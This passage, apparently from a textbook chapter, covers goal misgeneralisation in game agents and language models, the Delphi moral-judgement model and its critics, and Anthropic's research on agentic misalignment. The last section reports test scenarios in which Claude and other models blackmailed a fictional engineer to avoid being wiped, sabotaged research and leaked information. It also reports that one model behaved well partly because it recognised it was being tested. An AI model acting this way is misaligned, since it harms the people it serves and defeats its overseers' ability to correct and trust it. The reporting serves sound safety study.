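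*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes deliberately searching for informative levels. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, which produces the levels the agent needs. But the adversary can only vary what the level generator allows, so a developer still has to think of making the cheese movable, and by then has already worked out most of the fix.

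Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix an agent after training. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm used the images to construct two candidate reward functions, one that rewarded getting the coin and one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical image for each. After 100,000 more training steps with the coin function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. With an average of the two functions, which required no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%.

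These results need some caution because the algorithm is proprietary and the researchers were promoting their own company's product. The agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the researchers do not report how well an agent trained on moved coins from the start would have done. But asking a person seems sensible, because the training levels contained no information about which goal the designers meant, and one answer from someone who knew supplied it.

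### What earlier training leaves behind

The CoinRun agent had one task, but developers train language models in several stages with different aims. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how one stage affects the next. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made 12 goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, one on each of eight goals, making $12+12\times 8=108$ agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

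They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 games per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had determined what they should do with two objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score, and the scores correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is for a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

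Across the study, shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red things. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour had mattered more. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it may be difficult to guess in advance which feature an agent will pick up.

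Early preferences also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first could hinder learning about the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more strongly but crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of how preferences change during training. In a stripped-down version, an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape, and all weights start at zero. Training on a goal raises its two weights equally until they add up to 1, so each rises by

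$$\Delta w=\tfrac12\,(1-w_{\text{colour}}-w_{\text{shape}}).$$

| Training goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.5 when the second stage begins. It therefore reaches red crosses fairly often without having learned anything about crosses, and only half of the usual shortfall is left to learn from. Similarly, some of the real agents started the second stage without a drop in reward when the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

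The full model gives different features different strengths and lets training on one feature affect another. It predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how Brown and Young treated games in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage did 7 to 10 percentage points worse, so earlier training clearly mattered. But a version that left out the order of the stages came within one point of the full model. Order effects were real but explained little of the overall variation, and the hindering effect appeared only when the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young used only one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

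For a developer who discovers late that an agent has learned a proxy goal, the proxy's persistence is more worrying than the order effects, because further training may teach the right goal on the levels it uses but leave the old preference in place elsewhere.

### Goals or habits

An agent with no goal could behave the same way. A network that had only learned to press right and jump at obstacles would also miss the coin. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against the idea that future AI systems are likely to scheme, Belrose and Pope (2024) doubt that such systems have inner goals separate from their behaviour.

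The objection has some force for CoinRun. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a strict definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. An agent that has no memory and jumps at a wall forever shows little sign of having one. Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Yet when the wall was permeable, the part that chooses moves took the agent straight through the wall and away from it, so it is hard to name one thing that the whole network was pursuing.

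Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. In a given setting, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could also do the intended task, perhaps after a little extra tuning. Under this definition a sufficiently competent habit counts as a goal, so the dispute is partly about what "goal" means.

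Some of the dispute is about facts, though, and experiments could help settle it. Researchers could build a CoinRun level in which the only way to the right-hand end begins with a long detour to the left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while an agent that represented the right-hand end as a destination might find the detour. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some reward or by a fixed set of responses to what it sees. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that showed lost skill. But they generated those paths from their own rules, so the results check the test and don't show whether the CoinRun agent was goal-directed.

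*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked inside an agent's network and identified 11 channels, or sets of internal values, that seemed to track the cheese in a maze. Editing them sent the agent to squares the researchers had chosen, even though the cheese had not moved. Editing one channel scored an average of 0.647 on a measure of how reliably the agent took the path to the chosen square, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it. This is good evidence that the agent used an internal record of a target's location and didn't act only by reflex, but it doesn't show that the agent planned ahead.

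Whether the agent has a goal or only a habit makes no practical difference to the missed coin. The designers lose the coin either way, and adding levels with moved coins is a sensible fix for both. The distinction matters more when somebody tries to stop an agent. Suppose the water company's agent has learned to collect money by any means, and engineers take away its control of the valves. An agent with only a habit of shutting valves would then be harmless, but one that could represent the money as an outcome and plan towards it might start sending threatening letters instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes no firm position on how far existing networks have internally represented goals, but predicts that such goals will become much more extensive over time.

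### From a toy game to language models

CoinRun shows that a correct reward, a skilled agent and plenty of practice don't guarantee the intended goal. One clear example is enough to prove this, and the reasoning about ambiguous rewards doesn't depend on the game. But we can't infer from CoinRun how often the problem occurs in language models. These models are trained on an enormous variety of text before anyone rewards them for anything, so they may already have the concept that a small game-playing network has to learn from scratch.

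Language models can fail in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned from the examples that it must ask a question first.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99% of the time and was right on 26% of questions, about as often as guessing would be. When they trained the same model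 with the options shuffled, it was right on 67%.

Some models worked out the correct answer and still chose A. One calculated that one drink cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but answered A. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy, so greater ability may protect a model, but not reliably. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%, even though it is larger than the Qwen model whose accuracy collapsed.

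The same experiment included one moral question, about whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. The Qwen model that had learned to choose A picked killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. That answer is objectionable even if it comes from a simple habit of choosing A and not from a goal of killing. After 200 more training steps on maths questions with shuffled answers, the model still picked killing 70% of the time when it was option A. This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose killing, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general. It does show that a preference learned from harmless, correctly marked maths questions can affect a model's answer to a moral question.

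Mishra and colleagues knew what to shuffle because they had arranged the answers themselves. In CoinRun, everyone also agrees that the goal is to get the coin, and a program can check whether the agent got it. But a developer of a commercial model has to find out which features of its training always occur together, and some are easy to overlook because they are present throughout training. The chat format is one such feature if a model learns its safety rules mostly in conversation and then has to apply them while acting with tools.

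## Delphi: a model trained to give moral verdicts

The Qwen model that usually chose killing when it was option A had just been trained on maths questions, which contain no moral guidance. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington instead trained a language model, Delphi, directly on moral judgements. Delphi takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "It's rude". The researchers put it on a public website in October 2021, and visitors sent it more than four million queries.

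### 1.7 million everyday judgements

Most earlier work on machine ethics started from a few general principles. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, gave two reasons for starting from examples instead. AI systems were bad at applying abstract principles when those principles conflict, such as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. People also have not agreed on the principles, so scientists who chose them would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

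Delphi is based on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. Delphi does not implement his later addition that principles of justice should sometimes overrule those judgements, since many people can share the same prejudice.

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, merges five existing datasets.

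| Source | Items | What the items contain |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | A moral and an immoral way to act in the same situation |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Pairs of acts, with a judgement on which is worse |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Social media posts, with a judgement on whether they are offensive |
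| ETHICS | 20,948 | Short scenarios with a clear right answer |

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, supplied the judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe these workers as primarily educated, white and American in the journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

Delphi answers in two main formats. In the free-form format, it classifies an act as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual), then adds a short phrase. In the yes/no format, it agrees or disagrees with a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists". The researchers produced many of the yes/no items automatically by reversing rules of thumb. For example, the claim that it is kind to protect other people's feelings became the claim that it is rude, and the correct answer changed from yes to no.

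Delphi is a fine-tuned version of UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters that already had extra training on commonsense questions. A model needs commonsense knowledge to give the right verdict on, for instance, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. The fine-tuning, on the Norm Bank, took about 72 hours.

### What 92.8% accuracy measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was correct on 92.8% of held-out items, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. The detailed results show that these two figures come from different measurements.

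| Percentage correct | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | GPT-3 with no examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Free-form, negative or not | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
| Free-form phrases, rated by people | 91.2 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Yes/no phrases, rated by people | 94.3 | 81.6 | – | – |

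Delphi's 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, where three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, but GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of its automatic scores in the second and third rows. On the crowdworkers' ratings, GPT-3 with 30 examples averaged 82.8%, so Delphi led by about ten points, not the more than thirty between 92.8% and 60.2%. Delphi was clearly the better predictor on both measures, with a larger lead on the automatic scores.

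The first row shows that Delphi was wrong about a fifth of the time when it had to separate good acts from those that are up to the individual. The researchers merged the two classes because the boundary between them is often unclear. Merging them is reasonable for an act like eating apples, but the distinction matters more in deciding whether helping a sick neighbour is admirable or merely optional.

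OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict people's moral judgements. However, Delphi was trained on about 1.39 million items from these crowdworkers, while GPT-4 was given none in its prompt. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's average automatic score by about 15 points, so part of the gap between GPT-4 and Delphi may come from GPT-4's lack of examples of this group's labels and habits.

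The held-out items put the same kinds of situation into new sentences. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, which the researchers turned into 971,620 free-form items by rephrasing acts as questions and adding background. Even if they kept all versions of a rule on the same side of the split, the test acts came from the same forums as the training acts and were judged by the same sort of people. ETHICS also left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. In the notation of expected error, Delphi's 92.8% measures performance under $P$, which here consists mostly of everyday American disputes. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, or roughly 1,400 items, which suggests that most of the test was fairly easy for a model that already had common sense.

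Two other experiments better show how Delphi handles new situations. The researchers wrote 259 situations by hand, adding context of varying complexity to simple acts. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them, while GPT-3 scored 72.6% with 30 examples and 75.4% with three. They also fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from a dataset of hate speech and tested it on a different dataset, in which the hatred was mostly implicit. It beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5% in one comparison and 1.3% in another. Training on everyday verdicts therefore carried over to some new material, although the researchers had chosen the material themselves.

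Variety in the training examples seems to have mattered more than their number. A model trained only on simple acts, such as "speaking", reached 87.1%, while one trained on a mixture that included "speaking loudly in a library" reached 89.7% with one seventh as many examples. Varied examples also helped in CoinRun.

### One phone call in several contexts

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi by changing the context of a single act. These are some of its answers about ignoring a phone call.

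| Whose call, and when | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| A friend's | It's rude |
| A friend's, just after a fight with them | It's reasonable |
| A friend's, during working hours | It's okay |
| A friend's, outside working hours | It's rude |
| Your parents' | It's rude |
| Your parents', if they abandoned you | It's okay |
| Your boss's, during working hours | It's wrong |
| Your boss's, during working hours, if you are in a meeting | It's okay |
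| Your boss's, outside working hours | It's ok |

These are sensible answers, and a simple list of good and bad words could not have produced them. Suppose a program gave each caller and each time of day a fixed score, added the two, and accepted ignoring the call if the total reached a threshold $t$. Let $f$ and $b$ be the scores for a friend and a boss, and $w$ and $o$ those for working hours and other hours. The answers would require

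$$f+w\ge t>f+o\ \Rightarrow\ w>o,\qquad b+o\ge t>b+w\ \Rightarrow\ o>w,$$

which is impossible. Delphi must have learned that the effect of the hour depends on the caller. A person writing rules by hand could add this exception, but would then need others for meetings, fights and absent parents. The qualification problem that McCarthy described is much less troublesome here, because the model fills in many exceptions that nobody listed.

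Delphi's answers contain no reasons. It might label ignoring a boss's call during a meeting as acceptable, for example. That verdict could depend on the fact that answering would disturb colleagues, or on phrases about meetings tending to appear beside lenient verdicts in the training data. The two explanations predict different answers if the meeting is a video call that only the user joined and then forgot to leave.

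### Errors on the public website

Visitors to the website soon found that they could easily get Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The website added a disclaimer within days, and later made users accept a set of conditions before asking questions. In another of the article's examples, Delphi said that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The order makes sense, but most people would object at $15 million or well below it.

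Small differences in wording could also change the verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable, though this pair is weak evidence because a cyborg is still partly human. Delphi had a clearer weakness in judging excuses for breaking the law. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers acknowledged that it struggled with potentially unlawful acts, giving the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. In the phone-call examples, an added circumstance often did excuse the act, so a model could learn to treat such circumstances as excuses too readily.

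Jiang and colleagues measured social bias more systematically. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave $38\times 213=8{,}094$ statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed everyone should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall but on 6.1% of those about economic status, including some about poor, homeless and rich people. It made no errors on statements about gender or sexual orientation.

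When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Delphi's judgement may depend too much on a single word. Alternatively, Delphi may have partly treated the first wording as a claim about how the world is, and in many places poor people's rights do go unprotected. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so 1.3% may overstate the prejudice in Delphi's moral verdicts.

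The team then tried two repairs. For the first, called Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race and gender, and had at least three crowdworkers check Delphi's answer to each. They trained a new model on the results and the Norm Bank. The error rate on the rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is the same approach as Waymo's patches, and it depends on users first finding the errors.

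The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, brought rules back. It breaks a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on them. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and then searches for the overall judgement that best resolves the contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on hostile queries from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. That seems a good trade if the system might otherwise approve of genocide. But somebody had to choose Gert's rules, and the researchers had hoped to avoid that kind of choice by having the model learn from examples.

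### Customs that the annotators did not share

Delphi's answers reflected some foreign customs. It called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also called eating with the left hand "normal" in India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider this unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's judgements agreed less with those of people from some cultures, including those of non-English-speaking countries. Testing on held-out items would not reveal this, because American crowdworkers supplied both the training judgements and the answer key.

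Recruiting more people from other countries should fix the verdicts on table manners when the question mentions the country. If the question doesn't mention it, the model lacks the fact that decides the case, as the water company's model did. Mixing Indian and American judgements would then only change which people get the wrong answer.

For other questions, local data could make things worse. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the critics Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that most people in some parts of Europe are hostile towards Roma people. A model that predicted local opinion there more accurately might be more likely to approve of a landlord who turns a Roma family away. Which hand to eat with depends on local custom, but most people who oppose discrimination don't think it becomes acceptable where it is popular.

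Jiang and colleagues respond that people's moral systems also have much in common, citing research on cooperation in 60 societies and on moral decisions by 70,000 people in 42 countries. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks there are no general moral patterns for a model to learn. It helps less in disputed cases, where a developer must still decide whose judgement to use.

### The case against automated verdicts

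Talat and colleagues first published their critique in November 2021, a month after Delphi appeared, as *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They were more interested in whether anyone should build such a model than in Delphi's embarrassing answers, and they called models of this kind unsafe however accurate they were.

Some of their objections concern the data. Many items in the Norm Bank came from Reddit, and not all the judgements were about morality. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", though this is a health matter. It gave "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both for Mormons and for pregnant women, so its output did not distinguish religious rules and medical advice from ethics. Short descriptions can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger may be the weapon or something the victim has.

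Their deeper objection is to averaging moral judgments. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be very close to the truth, because the ox has a weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. Moral disagreements have no comparable measurement to check the average against. In the 19th century, a model trained on majority opinion in a slave-owning society might have approved of slavery. Opponents changed that opinion by arguing against it, but a model that treats the majority as correct would have counted their views as errors.

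The mathematics of training supports part of this objection. For a situation $s$, let $q(j\mid s)$ be the share of people who give verdict $j$, and $p(j\mid s)$ the probability that the model gives it. Training of this type minimises the *cross-entropy*

$$-\sum_j q(j\mid s)\,\log p(j\mid s),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. So if 60% of people call an act rude and 40% call it okay, the ideal model learns the 60/40 split. The disagreement is lost only when the system prints its likeliest answer, "It's rude". Showing the percentages would keep it but, as with the water company's divided reviewers, would not settle the question.

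Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's views. A survey can show that most respondents disapprove of an act, whereas Delphi labels the act wrong, which amounts to guidance on what to do. A survey can usefully record conflicting views, but moral guidance that adopts all of them contradicts itself. Finally, a verdict without reasons gives people nothing to argue with, and it is unclear who is responsible for it. The crowdworkers never saw the new situation and have no control over how the model uses their past judgements.

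Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is an experiment, not an authority on how to live, and is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They say that releasing the Norm Bank does not mean they endorse the judgements in it. They also accept that crowdsourced judgements contain shared prejudices, and cite Rawls in support of correcting them with principles of justice.

That reply seems sincere, but the bias experiment shows how hard it is to remain purely descriptive. If Delphi were only supposed to predict what American crowdworkers would say, an unfair verdict about homeless people would be an error only when those workers disagreed with it. The researchers needed a standard from outside the data to call such a verdict biased regardless of what the workers thought. They chose the Universal Declaration, which was a sensible moral judgment of their own.

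The objections about soy milk, ambiguous phrases and American annotators are specific to Delphi, and better data could remove many of them. The objection to averaging applies to any model that learns only from verdicts, because verdicts show what people concluded but not whether they had good grounds. Such models also go out of date when moral opinion changes. Training on reasons instead of verdicts, as Anthropic later tried with Claude, could help with both problems, though people can give bad reasons too.

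The objection about accountability is serious, but it has little to do with learning from verdicts. Robodebt used a written formula, and its victims also struggled to find anyone who would answer for the result. Talat and colleagues go too far in treating automated verdicts as incompatible with ethical debate. A website reporting that "about 60% of American crowdworkers would call this rude" would no more end a debate than a newspaper poll does. The danger depends mostly on whether an institution acts on the output and whether the people affected can challenge it.

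### Predicting, giving reasons and acting

Predicting what people would say about an act, giving sound reasons for a judgement, and acting well when able to do something are separate abilities, though discussions of moral AI often treat them as one. The Norm Bank scores measure only the first. Mishra and colleagues' maths experiment showed that correct reasoning doesn't guarantee the matching choice. Good conduct may also require neither prediction nor reasoning. Talat and colleagues point out that seat belts protect people without understanding ethics. A valve that physically cannot close on a dialysis patient's supply would do the same.

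Recent research makes a related distinction between *moral performance*, giving acceptable answers, and *moral competence*, giving them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) attributes the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties from the same work. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and a language model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. The review adds that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. No test of a model's answers could show that it meets that definition, so researchers have mostly tested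 something more modest.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral issue and then scoring only the verdict. It proposes scoring five abilities separately: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining what reasons they provide, combining them into a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. Delphi can only return a verdict, so it cannot ask for more information. If the question is whether to disconnect a household whose water bill is 95 days overdue, the best answer might be to ask whether anyone there depends on the water for medical treatment.

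The evidence on reasons has become more favourable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier studies underestimated language models because open-ended questions did not draw out everything they could say. In the study, frontier models wrote *rubrics*, lists of what a good analysis of a case should cover. These captured 83% to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, which is much better than Delphi could do. But if a human rubric has 20 considerations, the models miss two or three, and the score doesn't show whether those are minor or should decide the case. A model can also list the right considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves.

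Another way to test competence is to change details that shouldn't matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) does this with 1,000 short scenarios, which cover many combinations of social settings and moral concerns so that the results don't depend on one subject. Eight models picked out the morally relevant features before and after the text was altered. The alterations significantly changed how many features every model listed, yet the paper is optimistic about their competence overall. A longer list isn't necessarily a different judgement, since a model can split one concern into two. Still, an auditor who relied on the length of the list would reach different conclusions about the same case depending on how it was written.

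Researchers can also check whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, which doesn't require choosing people to define the right answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes structural conditions for this and argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses *transitivity*, the condition that a model which ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience. A model that fails has no single ranking for developers to inspect or correct. Passing doesn't show that a model's ranking is good, because a model that consistently put obedience above human life would also pass.

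None of these tests measures how a model acts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* itself cites work by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), who found that moral competence in language did not carry over to understanding norms in physical and social settings. People show a similar gap. In a 2016 experiment cited by Talat and colleagues, participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. An agent's task is also harder because nobody asks it a moral question. The water company's agent would be told to collect overdue bills, and would have to notice the dialysis machine mentioned in a customer's old email before it could use any of its moral knowledge.

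## Claude: safety training in chat that did not carry over to agents

In 2025, Anthropic found this gap between moral knowledge and conduct in Claude 4, a family of language models whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. In tests using fictional scenarios, models given tools and a goal to protect sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

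In one test, Claude handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe Claude, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that he is having an affair. Nobody asks Claude to do anything harmful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the typical reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model called the plan "an ethical gray area" and acknowledged that it could count as blackmail, but went ahead because it could not serve American interests once decommissioned.

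Researchers call this *agentic misalignment*, which means that an agent takes a harmful action to avoid failing or being replaced, although no user asked for harm. Other models did it too. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites blackmail rates of up to 96% among agents from the leading developers. Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original scenarios as contrived and notes that they put the agent under immediate time pressure.

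Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour.

1. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident.
2. Training for other purposes, such as greater capability, might have generalised badly.
3. The safety training might have had a gap. In a situation it did not cover, the model would fall back on habits from its first training on large amounts of text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people.

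They think the third is largely right. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had associated good conduct with a character called Claude, and that an AI with another name was closer to the AIs in fiction. But the model still sabotaged research quite often when the AI was named Claude.

The researchers also found that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did stories about well-behaved AI systems, even with no change to the later training. Further reinforcement learning then improved the models' behaviour, including that of a model given neither the better data nor the stories. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the models would probably have behaved worse.

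This evidence is stronger against the first explanation than the second. The reinforcement learning in that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show whether training on other skills causes damage. Fixing the problem with extra safety data also doesn't establish what caused it, since that data might suppress bad behavior whatever its cause.

Other experiments make it more plausible that models can behave safely in chat but not when using tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard training on human feedback. It then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks with tools. Claude 4's safety training gave almost no weight to situations with tools,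 so the models' good behavior in chat put no limit on how badly they might behave in those situations.

### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic first tried to fix this by training on situations like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant rejected the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests, which give the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

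| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every transcript behind the 15% figure showed the right action in a situation very like the test, yet training on them removed only about a third of the harmful behaviour. To get transcripts with better reasoning, the researchers added text to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The text described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. The researchers then deleted this text and trained the model on the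 resulting responses.

Two of the published transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, produced without the added text, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It writes mainly about the safety problems the rival has caused, then says it will not commit sabotage. In the other, an AI has a chance to alter performance data. It reasons that this would be falsification, objects that the comparison between the two systems is unfair, and decides to say so through proper channels. Both AIs act correctly, but a model that imitates the first probably gets more practice at dwelling on its goal than at considering which ways of pursuing it are acceptable.

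Delphi had learned from verdicts alone, and these results suggest that training on reasons as well adds something. The reasons here are the explanations in the model's visible answers, because the researchers had turned off its separate thinking mode.

Fine-tuning a model on transcripts selected for good behaviour can leave it worse than before. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on transcripts of agents doing harmless work, the rate of leaking information in later tests rose from 4.6% to 11.0% when Claude had generated the transcripts, and to 15.5% when Google's Gemini had. Blackmail stayed close to zero. Claude and Gemini had the same instructions and tasks, so something in how each did the harmless work apparently affected the trained model's behaviour.

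### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from conversations in which Claude advises a user who wants to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid wants automatic defences to respond faster to attacks. Staff must currently approve any measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and the specialist asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. An earlier automatic response had mistakenly cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a number because the decision should be made by people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It suggests letting the system act alone when the effects are small and easy to reverse.

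The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, so training on dilemmas alone was not enough. After Claude drafted an answer, another instance of Claude rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than the original 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues consider the advice data less similar to the test than the refusal data, even though it worked better per token. In the test, the AI has its own goal, can use tools and may be replaced, whereas in the advice data it only talks to a person about that person's problem. A model trained on thousands of near-copies of the test could learn to recognise a threat followed by a secret it could exploit, and decline to exploit it only in that situation. The advice conversations don't contain that pattern, so a model that learned from them and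 passed the test must have learned something broader.

The advice-trained model had the best overall result on an automated assessment that covers more kinds of misbehaviour. Training on refusals had lowered the blackmail and sabotage rates but did not reduce misalignment on these wider measures.

The advice data was still somewhat related to the test. To generate it, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. They also compared many datasets on the same three tests, which makes the best-scoring one look a little better than it is. That could explain a difference between 3% and 1%, but hardly the fall from 22%.

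Anthropic had used training that closely resembled the test on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in many other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct experiment. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Its perfect score therefore seems to have depended partly on knowing that it was being tested.

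### Constitution documents, stories and unused tools

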